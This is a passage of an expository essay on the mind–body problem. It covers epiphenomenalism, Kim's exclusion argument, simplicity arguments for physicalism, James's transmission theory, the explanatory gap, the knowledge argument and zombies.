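Dualists who accept closure can reject mental causation instead. Epiphenomenalists believe that brain events cause experiences but that experiences have no physical effects. In 1874 T. H. Huxley, who held this view, compared the mind to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which contributes nothing to the engine's work. According to epiphenomenalists, the activity in the man's brain causes both his ache and the movement of his hand.

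This sounds absurd, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) points out that we are poor judges of what causes what. A falling barometer regularly comes before a storm without causing it, because low pressure causes both. People who touch a hot stove often pull their hands away before they feel any pain. Epiphenomenalists suggest that the man in our example differs from these people only in timing.

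A more serious objection concerns what we say about our experiences. Suppose the man says, "My hand is killing me." These words are sounds, which are physical, so on the epiphenomenalist's view the ache did not cause them. It then seems that he would have said the same thing if he had felt nothing, so his report is no evidence of his experience. The epiphenomenalist's own arguments would likewise be no evidence of experience, since a person without any could have written them.

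Epiphenomenalists reply that a report can be reliable even if the thing it describes didn't cause it. We can learn about a coming storm from a barometer, even though the storm hasn't affected it. In the same way, the brain activity that makes the man complain also produces his ache, so in our world he would not normally complain unless he ached. This is a good answer to the claim that the reports are unrelated to the experiences.

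But someone who relies on a barometer can also check the sky. Michael Pauen argued in 2006 that epiphenomenalists have no comparable way to check that the laws linking brain activity to experience hold. If those laws had never held, or had stopped holding yesterday, the man's brain would be in the same state, and he would still say that he remembered yesterday's ache. David Chalmers answers that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, so we do not learn about them through their effects. That may justify the man's belief that he aches now, but according to epiphenomenalism the ache still plays no part in explaining why he talks about it. *In Defence of Interactionism* argues that this kind of problem gives dualists a reason to prefer the view that experiences affect the brain. Baysan, in *Rejecting Epiphobia*, defends epiphenomenalism, arguing that it undermines neither our agency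 nor our knowledge of ourselves.

### From James's argument to new physics

William James raised another problem for epiphenomenalism in 1879. Things that are good for us, such as food and warmth, generally feel pleasant, and things that harm us generally hurt. If feelings affect behaviour, evolution can explain this match, since creatures that enjoyed being burned would have been less likely to survive. If feelings do nothing, creatures that found burns pleasant would have survived just as well, and the match looks like a remarkable coincidence.

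The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a reply in which "pleasure" means whatever feeling results from the brain's reward system, which makes us repeat what we have just done. Natural selection can explain why food activates this system, and therefore why food gives pleasure. But this explains only why the feeling is called "pleasure". James wanted to know why the feeling that goes with the reward system is not the one we actually have when we burn ourselves.

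In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2026) agrees with James. He starts from the claim that today's physics describes the behaviour of matter without referring to consciousness. He also thinks that a universe with the same physical history but no experiences is logically consistent, and therefore that an experience is not just another name for a physical process. If experiences nevertheless affect what matter does, he argues, there must be laws of motion that physicists have not found. Physicalists use closure to argue that the ache is physical, but Kent starts with a non-physical ache that has effects and concludes that closure is false, at least for the physics we now have.

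Kent concedes that living creatures show "no dramatic anomalies", so any new effects must be very subtle. He gives a credence of 0.2 to new laws connected with consciousness, and admits that he is still struggling to sketch a theory in which such laws would explain why feelings match what is useful. Physicalists can already explain this match. If pain is the brain activity that makes us avoid injuries, natural selection favoured pain by favouring that activity. Kent's case therefore depends on his claim that pain and the brain activity are distinct, which physicalists reject.

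In *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?*, Neven, Read and Rees (2021) propose a test of James's idea. They suggest that consciousness may be present throughout matter and that a physical force may be the expression of a preference. They would run programs on a large set of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and check whether some results come up more often than quantum theory predicts.

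The test faces serious difficulties. Noise in the qubits might hide a small departure. With about 100 qubits and 1,000 operations, it is also impossible to calculate how often each result should occur, so some departures would be undetectable even in principle. Neven and colleagues acknowledge that physicists who found a departure would add a new force to their equations, and could do so without referring to preferences. We would learn little about brains from a negative result unless we already believed that qubits have experiences. Some of Kent's other suggestions seem more relevant, such as experiments on living organisms and experiments in which widely separated people directly observe the results of linked quantum measurements.

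### Two causes for one movement

A dualist might accept both closure and mental causation and say that our movements regularly have two sufficient causes, one mental and one physical. Papineau objects that it would then be a mystery why the two always occur together. But Chalmers's psychophysical laws would explain this, since they guarantee that the right brain state comes with an ache.

The main problem is that the ache would still be redundant. Christopher Peacocke imagines someone who lights a bonfire by pressing a button, which also signals a friend to put a match to it. The two causes don't occur together by coincidence, but the fire would have started without the match. Similarly, the man's hand would have moved without his ache if the same brain activity had occurred. This is hardly what people mean when they say that the ache made him pull his hand out. And if there is always a sufficient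 physical cause, we never need a non-physical one to explain what people do.

Jaegwon Kim used similar reasoning against many of his fellow physicalists. Non-reductive physicalists, who include realization physicalists, hold that a brain state realizes the ache but that the ache is not identical to any type of brain state. Kim's exclusion argument, applied to the ice water, runs as follows:

1. The ache is distinct from the brain state that realizes it.
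2. By closure, the brain state (or some other physical event) is enough to make the hand move.
3. A movement does not have two distinct sufficient causes, except in rare cases such as the bullet and the lightning.
4. So the physical cause leaves no work for the ache to do.

Kim concluded that mental states can affect the body only if they reduce to physical ones. He thought that beliefs and desires reduce in this way because we can define them by their causes and effects. He thought that the felt qualities of experience do not reduce, so he suspected that they have no effects.

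Non-reductive physicalists usually reject Kim's third step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Naturalism*, they agree that it would be absurd for effects to have two independent causes as a general rule, but see no absurdity when one cause is nothing over and above the other. If a brick breaks a window, so do the atoms that make up the brick, but nobody counts these as two independent causes. Wilson's proposal that thirst has only some of the powers of its brain state is one way to spell this out. Dualists cannot use this reply, because they think the brain state could exist without the ache.

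Other philosophers say that the ache, rather than the brain state, is the cause. Suppose a pigeon pecks at tiles of any shade of red, and we show it a crimson one. The tile's being red is a better candidate for the cause of the peck than its being crimson, because the pigeon would have pecked at scarlet too. Likewise, if the man would have pulled his hand out whichever brain state had realized his ache, the ache is a better candidate than the brain state. This view is plausible, but it fits badly with closure because it seems to deny that the more specific physical state was the cause. *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Problem of Strong Closure* also argues that recent attempts to give closure a firmer basis, if they succeed, support a much stronger principle, which non-reductive physicalists may not be able to accept.

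Strong emergentists who think experiences have new powers face a harder choice, because they believe the ache is distinct from the brain state and so cannot compare it to a brick and its atoms. To move the hand, the ache must affect nerve cells, which philosophers call downward causation. Kim argued that if those cells already have sufficient physical causes, the ache contributes nothing to their activity.

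Emergentists usually respond by denying closure. Vicente explains that physics can study the most basic level of nature without explaining everything that happens there, because physical things in certain arrangements might produce something with powers of its own. So emergentists can agree that everything in the brain consists of particles and still expect some particles to move differently because of an ache. Lowe's version departs less from closure. He imagines a universe that at first contained only physical events. These eventually produced brains, and the brains produced non-physical aches that move hands. Every movement then has a sufficient physical cause somewhere in its past, but the ache is an indispensable link between them.

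These answers are coherent, and Kim's argument cannot refute them without evidence for closure. But they commit emergentists to a prediction. If the ache has a power that the brain state lacks, then the probability of some nerve cell firing between the ice water and the movement will differ from the probability calculated from physical conditions alone.

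## Simplicity and the best explanation of the link between brain and mind

Finding that nerve cells obey ordinary physical laws does not refute a dualist who accepts causal closure, because she can say that physical causes account for everything the brain does and that psychophysical laws add experiences to it. Physicalists usually answer that their view better explains what we already know. Melnyk supports this answer with two inductive arguments, whose premises make the conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it. He thinks the case has to rest on evidence, because we are unlikely to learn by reasoning alone whether any human minds are non-physical.

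### The record outside the mind

Scientists have strong evidence that chemical, geological, meteorological, astronomical and physiological phenomena are all physical or physically realized. Melnyk first argues that this is evidence that mental phenomena are too, even though none of the phenomena studied is mental. In his analogy, botanists who found that every non-carnivorous plant works by biochemistry would have some reason to expect the same of carnivorous plants before examining any.

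One objection is that success in showing that rocks and rainstorms are physical tells us little about minds, because we would expect rocks and rainstorms to be physical but would not expect minds to be. Melnyk replies that the success was a surprise, and that these facts seem obvious now only because scientists discovered them. Each kind of rock might have consisted of its own basic stuff, and each animal species of its own kind of matter. Aristotle thought that the heavens and the Earth had different basic constituents, and well into the twentieth century some people still resisted the idea that growth and metabolism are physical processes.

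Melnyk is right that nobody was entitled to expect this record. But the mind might differ from everything else in a way that matters. Similarly, someone who had tested only iron, copper, gold, tin and lead would conclude that all metals are solid at room temperature, but mercury is liquid.

A rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace shows what the induction assumes. If all *n* cases so far have turned out the same way, the rule gives the next case a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of doing so too. Melnyk lists eight kinds of non-mental phenomena, so the rule would give the mind a probability of 9/10 of being physical. That is much too high, because the rule treats the next case as a random draw from the same collection. Scientists solved the problems that suited their methods, and consciousness is among those left over. Melnyk's eight kinds also overlap, since the study of tissues is hardly independent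 of the study of cells.

The record does count against anyone who makes an exception of the mind only because it seems too different from matter. People once thought the same about the heavens and life. A dualist needs a reason that did not apply equally well to those cases. Chalmers's reason is that scientists explained life by explaining what living things do, whereas an experience also feels a certain way.

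### Why thinking seems to need a brain

Melnyk's second argument starts from the finding that, for any mental state a person is in, some distinctive kind of activity must be going on in their brain at the same time. He relies on studies in which people did mental arithmetic, pictured a scene, rehearsed a movement without making it, or paid attention to a part of the body that nothing was touching. In each case, particular brain regions became especially active. These tasks matter because they seem far removed from taking in sensations and moving muscles, the two jobs for which almost everyone agrees we need a brain.

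Scans show only that brain activity accompanies thinking. The evidence that thinking *needs* that activity comes mostly from brain damage and anaesthesia. Since nobody has studied every kind of thought, Melnyk's finding is a generalisation from a large sample.

If physicalism is true, the finding is no surprise. Whatever realizes our thoughts is presumably in the brain, so we can't have the thoughts without the brain activity. A dualist can also explain the finding, but only by supposing that basic laws of nature tie each kind of mental state to some kind of brain activity. Melnyk thinks this explanation is worse because it requires an extra kind of thing in the world and a huge number of extra laws. Dualists also face questions that physicalists don't. Why do the laws link pain to one kind of brain activity rather than another? Why couldn't non-physical minds do most of their thinking without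 brain activity, apart from taking in information from the senses and sending commands to the muscles?

That last question is hard for substance dualists. If a soul did our thinking, we might expect brain injuries to cut people off from the world, as blindness or paralysis does, but we would not expect an injury to leave someone alert and able to talk yet unable to do simple sums. Property dualists are in a better position, since they never thought that minds could work without brains.

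Melnyk thinks dualists could have made up for these disadvantages by explaining something that physicalists couldn't. If the first physiologists to open human skulls had found them empty or full of blood, they would have had no physical candidate complex enough to produce human behaviour, and would have had to suppose that something else produced it. Instead they found the brain, and Melnyk thinks that no human behaviour now requires a non-physical cause. But most property dualists introduced psychophysical laws to explain why there is any experience at all, not to explain behaviour, and Melnyk accepts that their best hope lies in a priori arguments.

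### Smart and Ockham's razor

Ockham's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is the principle that we should not suppose more things exist than we need to. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, gave it as his main reason for thinking that sensations are brain processes. Biologists were coming to see organisms as physical and chemical mechanisms, and sensations would be the only things left out if they were not brain processes. He called such exceptions "nomological danglers", Herbert Feigl's term for things connected to the rest of nature by laws of their own.

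Smart expected physicists to discover new kinds of basic law, but only about simple things such as particles. A psychophysical law would apply only to arrangements of perhaps billions of nerve cells. He thought such a law would be unlike anything known in science, and that a philosophical argument that seemed to require one probably contained a mistake.

Smart also held that experiments could settle only part of the dispute. They can show whether sensations are processes in the brain or in the liver, and the evidence clearly favours the brain. But he thought no conceivable experiment could decide between his view and epiphenomenalism. He compared the epiphenomenalist to Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who believed that God created the Earth about 4000 BC, complete with eroded cliffs and fossils of animals that had never lived. No evidence can count against this belief, but scientists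 don't take it seriously because it leaves millions of facts unexplained, such as why pterodactyl fossils have the shapes they do.

The comparison is a little unfair. Gosse's theory leaves every fossil as a separate brute fact, whereas a psychophysical law would cover every case of a given experience. How bad it is to leave such laws unexplained depends on how many there would have to be. Smart imagined many complicated laws, as does Melnyk. Chalmers hopes for a few simple ones, which would be much easier to accept, but nobody has yet stated them.

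Smart called his reasons "largely a confession of faith". According to *Mind-Body Identity and Irreducible Properties*, he gave up the identity theory for a time in the 1960s, then returned to it and blamed mental exhaustion. He later had doubts about simplicity too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* quotes him in 1984 suggesting that we may treat simplicity as a guide to metaphysical truth because of older theological ideas, since "we expect God to have created a beautiful universe". Someone without that expectation needs another reason to think that the simpler theory is more likely to be true.

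Like Smart, Lycan is a materialist who admits that his conviction is stronger than his arguments justify. In *Giving Dualism its Due*, he writes that the standard objections to dualism are not very convincing and that he does not proportion his belief to the evidence.

### Why scientists prefer simple theories

Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, asks why scientists are right to prefer simple theories and whether their reasons also apply to the mind–body problem. He examines four accounts and concludes that none of them helps physicalists.

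According to the empiricist account, scientists have used Ockham's razor with great success, so it is probably reliable. The argument may be circular, since we might need the razor to rule out odd alternative explanations of that success. Even if the argument works, philosophers have no similar record of success. Until we know why simplicity is a good guide in science, we can't tell whether it is a good guide elsewhere.

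The boundary asymmetry account gives a mathematical reason to favour simpler theories. For any set of facts there is a simplest theory but no most complex one, because we can always add something. The probabilities of all these endless levels of complexity must add up to 1, so they must eventually shrink towards zero, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do. This reasoning suits planets, since an astronomer who explains an odd orbit by one unseen planet could have supposed two, or 83. Huemer denies that physicalism and dualism are steps in such a series, because both sides believe in mental and physical states and disagree about how the two are related.

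One of Huemer's critics replies that physicalists and dualists also disagree about how many basic kinds of thing there are. Physicalists believe in one, dualists in two, and somebody could believe in three or four. The reply is fair but helps physicalists little. As Huemer notes, the argument requires only that the probabilities eventually shrink as the number of kinds grows, so two kinds could still be more probable than one.

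The numerousness account starts from the fact that complex theories usually outnumber simple ones. If the truth is as likely to be simple as complex, the half of the probability that goes to complex theories is divided among more candidates, so each gets less. Huemer points out that this seems to count against physicalism, which is one of at least three theories with a single basic kind of thing. The others are idealism and neutral monism, which holds that the basic kind is neither mental nor physical. If these three split one half of the probability, each would get 1/6, whereas dualism would get 1/2. Huemer does not conclude that dualism is more probable, because he thinks that any such way of dividing up the theories is arbitrary.

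His critic answers that he has left out most of the dualisms. If there are four possible kinds of basic stuff, there are four one-kind theories and six two-kind theories. If each group gets half the probability, each one-kind theory gets 1/8 and each two-kind theory gets 1/12, so the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of physicalism over mind–body dualism. The odds are even with three kinds and 2 to 1 with five, so they depend on how many kinds of stuff we can think of. It is hard to believe that thinking of a fifth kind should make anyone more confident that pain is a brain state.

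Huemer finds the likelihood account the most promising of the four. Suppose your lamp and computer go off at the same moment. This could be a power cut, or a blown bulb and a computer crash. The power cut is the better explanation because it could only have turned both off together, whereas two separate breakdowns could have happened hours apart. Now suppose you left both on and came back six months later to find them off. A power cut is still the simpler explanation, but it would have to have begun within a few hours of your return. Two breakdowns in six months are much more likely. So simplicity counts in a theory's favour when the simpler theory fits fewer possible observations and the actual observations are among them.

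On this account, physicalism would have an advantage if it fitted fewer possible findings about the brain than dualism does, but Huemer argues that it fits no fewer. Whatever brain activity had turned out to go with pain, a dualist could have proposed a law linking the two, and a physicalist could just as easily have said that pain is that activity.

### What physicalists risked

Huemer's critic thinks Huemer has misidentified the evidence. Physicalists predicted that some kind of brain activity would go with pain, though not which kind, and dualists did not have to predict this. The prediction turned out to be right, but if researchers had looked hard and found that the same pain went with no particular kind of brain activity, identity theorists would have been in trouble.

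Huemer replies that most physicalists accept multiple realizability, so they do not expect each kind of experience to match one kind of brain state. They are committed only to the claim that the mental supervenes on the physical. If two people seemed physically identical but had different experiences, a physicalist could always suppose a hidden physical difference.

Evidence can count against a theory without refuting it. Suppose the same current at the same spot in one patient's brain had distorted how a face looked on Monday, produced a smell on Tuesday and done nothing on Wednesday, and no measurement of the brain explained the changes. Physicalists would have had to keep supposing hidden differences in the brain, and their view would have become steadily less plausible, but nothing like this has happened.

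Suppose that physicalism makes it certain that experiences will correlate with brain activity, and that a loose dualism, which says only that minds and brains interact somehow, gives such a correlation a probability of 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.5, or 2. After observing the correlation, someone who started with a credence of 0.5 in each view would have odds of 2 to 1 in favor of physicalism, which is a credence of about 0.67.

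A dualism with strict psychophysical laws also makes the correlation certain. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so if these were the only two hypotheses, the same person's credence in physicalism would stay at 0.5.

Most people who take dualism seriously would not be sure in advance which version is right. Suppose someone divides her credence in dualism equally among the versions.

| Hypothesis | Credence before | Probability of the correlation | Credence after |
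|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | 0.50 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Dualism with strict laws | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Loose dualism | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

Finding a correlation between brain and mind makes physicalism and dualism with strict laws slightly more probable, in the same proportion, and makes loose dualism less probable. Further correlations have the same effect. If loose dualism gave each of ten correlations an independent probability of one half, finding all ten would favour physicalism over it by 1,024 to 1, but physicalism would still be twice as probable as dualism with strict laws.

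However, dualists who add strict laws only because the correlations turned up have to ask how probable such laws seemed beforehand. A dualist who thinks minds could have been linked to brains in many ways, or not at all, should have given strict laws a low initial credence, perhaps 0.05 rather than 0.25. Chalmers need not agree, because he thinks experience is part of the natural order and would expect it to obey laws, as mass and charge do. So the disagreement is partly about what to believe before looking at the brain, and we can't settle that with the numbers in the table.

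### Two theories that expect the same observations

The ratio is 1 because both theories imply that pain occurs when and only when a particular kind of brain activity, B, does. The identity theorist holds that pain is B, while the dualist holds that pain is something else and that a law guarantees the correlation.

The theory that pain is brain state B and the theory that pain is only correlated with B both predict that a patient will stop reporting pain if a surgeon suppresses B, and will complain if she produces B with an electrode. Finding pain without B would refute both theories. Looking more closely at the brain does not help, because it only tells us more about B. Richard Brandt and Jaegwon Kim analysed the relation between identity and correlation in *The Logic of the Identity Theory* (1967). The identity implies the correlation, so every observation that supports one supports the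 other, but the correlation does not imply the identity. The two theories differ over what would happen in worlds with other basic laws, where no one can run an experiment.

Only dualists who accept closure are safe in this way, because the others make predictions about nerve cells that physiologists could test.

Since no observation can decide between physicalism and its rivals, physicalists often appeal to simplicity. The philosopher Elliott Sober has long studied when this is legitimate, and he denies that Ockham's razor has a single justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks an appeal to simplicity is only as good as the assumptions about the particular subject that support it. So an argument that works for evolutionary trees may not work for minds. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, quotes him as saying that he is often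 skeptical of philosophical uses of the razor that have no connection with the scientific ones he understands.

One scientific use of simplicity is in a formula that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed in 1973. Scientists can make a theory fit existing data better by adding adjustable numbers, but such theories often predict new data badly. Akaike's formula estimates how well a theory will predict by measuring its fit and subtracting one point for each adjustable number. Sober's *Ockham's Razor and the Mind-Body Problem* (2018) applies this method to the choice between the identity theory, functionalism (which defines mental states by what they do) and dualism, all of which fit a perfect correlation between brain states and mental states.

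Suppose a researcher records on many occasions whether someone is in pain and whether B is present. A loose dualist can adjust both how often pain occurs with B and how often it occurs without B. An identity theorist can adjust neither, because the theory requires these frequencies to be 1 and 0. If the correlation is perfect, the loose dualist can fit it by choosing 1 and 0, but Akaike's formula still subtracts two points for the two adjustable numbers. It subtracts nothing from a dualist with a strict law, since the law also fixes the numbers. This kind of simplicity therefore counts against loose dualism but doesn't favor the identity theory over strict dualism. Moreover, Akaike's formula estimates how well a theory will predict, and a theory can predict perfectly and still be wrong about what pain is.

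Sober's *Ockham's Razor*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, distinguishes two forms of the principle. Under the razor of silence, we don't assert that something exists if we don't need it, while under the razor of denial we say that it does not exist. The razor of silence is much easier to defend, because someone who asserts less has fewer ways to be wrong. But it would only make us agnostic about non-physical properties. Physicalists deny that there are any, so they need the razor of denial.

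Lange thinks that Sober and Huemer have been too pessimistic. He argues that simplicity is relevant when philosophers try to state the principles behind a practice, such as giving scientific explanations. He adds that it would be awkward if simplicity mattered there but not when we ask what exists, since some philosophical topics involve both. This is a reason to keep looking for a justification for preferring physicalism, but it does not yet supply one. Simplicity may reasonably make someone lean towards the identity theory, but I would not give it much more weight than that.

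### Could the brain transmit consciousness?

A strict correlation between brain and mind is also compatible with the brain transmitting consciousness instead of producing it. In a lecture published as *Human Immortality* (1898), William James accepted that thought is a function of the brain but pointed out that things can have functions of different kinds. A kettle produces steam, while a coloured window lets some light through and determines its colour. James suggested that the brain might similarly let through consciousness that already exists elsewhere. When a brain decayed, the consciousness it had let through would disappear from our world, but its source would remain.

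James argued that scientists observe only that brain states and conscious states vary together, which we would expect whether the brain produces consciousness or only transmits it. He added that nobody understands how a brain could produce consciousness, so the production theory is no less mysterious than his transmission theory. He was right on both points. Showing that brain damage affects the mind does not by itself refute him, since damage to a transmitter would also affect what it transmits.

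Some effects of brain damage count against James's view. Dementia can make people forget their children's names or turn a kind person callous. His defenders often compare the brain to a radio, but while a broken radio may crackle or go silent, it doesn't change the newsreader's memory or character. James could answer that the brain is more like the coloured window, which shapes what passes through it. But then the brain has to shape our memories, tastes, moods and ability to see movement, and the more it shapes, the less the source contributes, until all that comes from outside is consciousness with no particular character.

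The theory also needs some way for consciousness to reach the body. If consciousness affects nerve cells, the theory conflicts with the evidence for causal closure. If it doesn't, James would face the same problems as the epiphenomenalists he had criticised. We know about radio waves because we can detect them without the radio in question, for example with another receiver, but nobody has found an independent way to detect the consciousness that brains are supposed to transmit.

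None of this makes transmission impossible. A defender can always adjust the theory so that the source and the filter together produce exactly what we observe. But the theory then fits the data only in the way that dualism with strict laws does, and it adds a source of consciousness that such dualism doesn't need.

### Do identities explain correlations?

Melnyk's argument from the brain assumed that physicalists can explain why experiences and brain activity go together. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), Kim denied this, at least for physicalists who rely on identity, because he thought identities do not explain correlations. To explain why two things go together, we normally describe a mechanism or a common cause that connects them. But if pain is brain state B, then "pain occurs whenever B occurs" means only that B occurs whenever B occurs, which needs no explanation.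 Smart had made a similar point when he wrote that we can correlate a burglar with his footprints, but not with himself. On Kim's view, the identity theorist denies that there is a correlation instead of explaining it, and so can't claim that identity is the *best* explanation of it.

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker defended identities in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999). They imagine historians in the distant future, some of whom study Mark Twain while others study Samuel Clemens. A Clemens scholar sees a list of the events in Twain's life and is astonished to find that they match those in Clemens's. Somebody then points out that Twain was Clemens. It would be silly to go on asking what mechanism made the two lives match, or to ask why Twain was Clemens, although we can ask how anyone knows.

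This answers much of Kim's objection. Whether or not we call the identity an explanation, it removes a coincidence that would otherwise need explaining, which is a reason to believe it. Dualists, by contrast, must accept the correlation as a basic law. The identity also makes other explanations possible. If a physiologist works out how B makes the face muscles contract, she has explained how pain makes people wince, provided that pain is B. If pain only accompanies B, she has explained why people wince when they are in pain, but not how the pain makes them do it.

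Kim replied that an identity merely lets us redescribe what the physiologist has already explained. That is true, but we are entitled to the new description only if the identity holds. A more serious difficulty is that we have better evidence that Twain was Clemens than that pain is B. Besides matching two lists, historians can follow one man from Missouri to Connecticut, find him signing both names, and confirm that Twain and Clemens were never in different places at once. For pain and B, the matching lists are nearly all we have, and a dualist who believes that strict laws link the two expects the lists to match as well. It is also easy to understand how one man could have two names, but many philosophers can't see how a pattern of nerve activity could be the same thing as a pain.

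## Whether experience can be deduced from facts about the brain

Chalmers offers a general reason why people find it so hard to see how a pattern of nerve activity could be a pain. In 1995 he divided the problems of consciousness into easy ones and a hard one. The easy problems are to explain abilities, such as how people tell colours apart, pay attention or report what they see. He expects these to take a century or two to solve, but he calls them easy by comparison because scientists know they need to find a mechanism that performs the ability. Biologists explained the gene in the same way, by showing how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Anyone who accepted this but objected that it didn't explain how DNA is a gene would have misunderstood the word "gene".

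The hard problem is to explain why brain functions, such as sorting light by wavelength, come with experience. Someone could fully understand and accept a complete account of how the brain does this and still ask why red looks like anything at all. Chalmers complains that many researchers begin with this problem and end by solving an easy one. Workspace theorists, for example, may explain how information becomes available for speech and planning, but he asks why available information should feel like something.

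Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, had already called this difficulty the explanatory gap. He compared the claim that heat is the motion of molecules with the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres (nerve fibres that carry pain signals, which philosophers use to stand for whatever the right brain state turns out to be). Once physicists have explained how moving molecules make mercury expand and gases rise, nothing about heat is left to explain. Physiologists can likewise explain how firing C-fibres make people pull away from flames, but that doesn't explain why the firing hurts rather than feeling some other way or like nothing.

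An obvious reply is that some facts have no explanation. Physicists cannot derive the strength of gravity from anything more basic, and few people are troubled by this. Levine agrees about gravity, but he finds it odd that a brute fact should appear only in highly organised things such as brains. Smart made almost the same complaint against dualists when he called their psychophysical laws nomological danglers. If the link between C-fibres and pain is inexplicable, his complaint also applies to physicalists, even if they call the link an identity.

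Levine thinks that the gap concerns what we can understand, and that pain might still be a brain state. But the gap makes it hard to find out which one. Suppose we meet aliens whose nervous systems run on fluid and valves, and who scream when injured. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, in which case the aliens feel no pain. Or it might be a state that consists of either firing C-fibres or opening valves, in which case they do. Everything we know about human pain fits both claims. If we understood why the firing of C-fibres hurts, we could check whether the same explanation applied to opening valves.

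### Mary and the tomato

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson used the gap to argue that physicalism is false. His knowledge argument has forerunners, including Broad's archangel who could not deduce the smell of ammonia, but the version everyone discusses is about Mary. She is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including everything in a finished physics, chemistry and neurophysiology. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, sets out the argument like this:

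1. Before she leaves, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Before she leaves, some truths about other people are unknown to her, since she finds one out when she sees the tomato.
3. So there are truths about other people that physicalists leave out.

The argument is about other people because physicalists can agree that Mary learns something about herself. She had never seen red, so there was no fact about her own experience of red for her to know. But other people had been seeing red tomatoes all along. Jackson thinks she will realise that their experiences had a feature she knew nothing about, although she knew everything physical about them. He also denies that she could have worked this out in the room by thinking harder.

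Most people share this intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* cites a 2022 survey in which 82 percent of respondents said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. Mary has a partial real-life parallel in Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist who studied colour without being able to see any, but he knew only the science of his day. Nobody has ever known every physical fact about colour vision, so the survey shows only what people expect of Mary, and they may be wrong.

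Paul Churchland objected that the argument seems to refute dualism too. If a dualist lectured Mary on her black-and-white television about the non-physical qualities of experience, she would still learn something when she saw the tomato. Jackson answered that black-and-white lectures could include everything physicalists believe in, since physics can be taught without colour, but not everything dualists believe in.

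This answer assumes that books can convey every physical fact, which some physicalists deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Owen Flanagan distinguishes the claim that everything is physical from the claim that the language of the physical sciences can express everything. Mary's case might refute the second claim without refuting the first. A physicalist who gives this reply can't define physical facts as those that physicists or physiologists could state, and so needs another account of what makes a fact physical.

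### A world of zombies

A zombie, in philosophy, is an exact physical copy of a conscious person that has no experiences. It winces when it burns its hand and complains about the pain, but it feels nothing. No serious philosopher thinks that there are zombies, and Chalmers thinks that our laws of nature rule them out. His conceivability argument requires only that they make sense:

1. We can conceive of a physical copy of our world in which nobody has any experiences.
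2. If we can conceive of such a world, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If such a world is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Physicalists hold that every physical copy of our world contains the same experiences, so they can hardly deny that their view would be false if a zombie world were possible. The dispute is about whether we can really conceive of a zombie world and whether that would mean it is possible.

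In this argument, we can conceive of something only if the idea of it contains no contradiction. Someone who has never studied mathematics may think he can conceive of a largest prime number, but a short proof shows that the idea contradicts itself. Chalmers claims that no amount of reasoning would reveal a contradiction in the idea of a zombie.

Water seems to be a counterexample to the step from conceivable to possible, since we can conceive of water that isn't H2O but no possible world contains any. Chalmers answers that people who conceive of this have a genuine possibility in mind, a world with some other clear liquid in its lakes, but misdescribe it. If all such cases work this way, a physicalist has to say what possibility people are misdescribing when they think they conceive of a world without pain.

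Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, explains why this is difficult. Heat is the motion of molecules, and Kripke thinks it could not have been anything else. It seems as though it could because we confuse heat with the sensation by which we recognise it, and we can imagine molecules moving without anyone feeling them as hot, or something else producing the same sensation. We can't make the same mistake about pain, because pain *is* the sensation by which we recognise it. Anything that feels exactly like pain is pain, and if C-fibres could fire without anyone feeling pain, they could fire without pain.

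The image of God fixing every physical detail of the universe, which Chalmers borrowed, makes the same point. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving, though if He wants somebody to feel it, He also has to create living creatures with the right sensations. To create the firing of C-fibres, He only has to create creatures with working C-fibres. But it seems He would then have to do something more to make them feel the firing as pain, rather than as a tickle or nothing at all.

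Kripke acknowledged that he had not ruled out other physicalist explanations of why pain and C-fibre firing seem separable, and Levine offers one. If nothing we know about C-fibres explains why their firing hurts, we will be able to imagine the firing without the pain, whether or not they are the same thing. On this account, zombies are conceivable because we don't understand the link between brain and experience, so their conceivability doesn't show that the link isn't necessary. Chalmers and Kripke need a reason to think that an inexplicable link cannot be a necessary one.

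Physicalist replies to the two arguments fall into four main groups.

| Reply | What Mary gains when she sees red | Zombies |
|---|---|---|
| Ability hypothesis | Some abilities, but no new fact | Not conceivable on reflection |
| Illusionism | A new brain state, about which she is likely to be mistaken | No different from us |
| Special concepts | A new way of thinking about a fact she already knew | Conceivable but impossible |
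| Future science | Nothing that a fully worked-out science would leave out | Conceivable only until scientists explain experience |

### Does Mary learn a fact?

Daniel Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. He imagines that someone tries to trick her by making a blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She isn't fooled, because she knows exactly how blue and yellow objects affect people and notices that the banana affects her in the wrong way for a yellow object. According to Gertler's *The Knowledge Argument*, Dennett holds that we think she would learn something only because we can't really conceive of knowing all the relevant physical facts.

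The usual answer to the banana story is that Mary may well be able to identify blue the first time she sees it, but if she thinks "So this is what people call blue", she still seems to have learned something, which she immediately connects with what she already knew.

Dennett's point about our ignorance is harder to dismiss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tom McClelland turns it into a dilemma. If we have no reason to think that a finished science would leave out what it is like to see red, we should not trust our intuition about Mary. If we do have a reason, it is enough to refute physicalism without her. This seems right, so her story is best treated as an illustration, and the argument against physicalism has to come from a general claim about what physical facts can explain.

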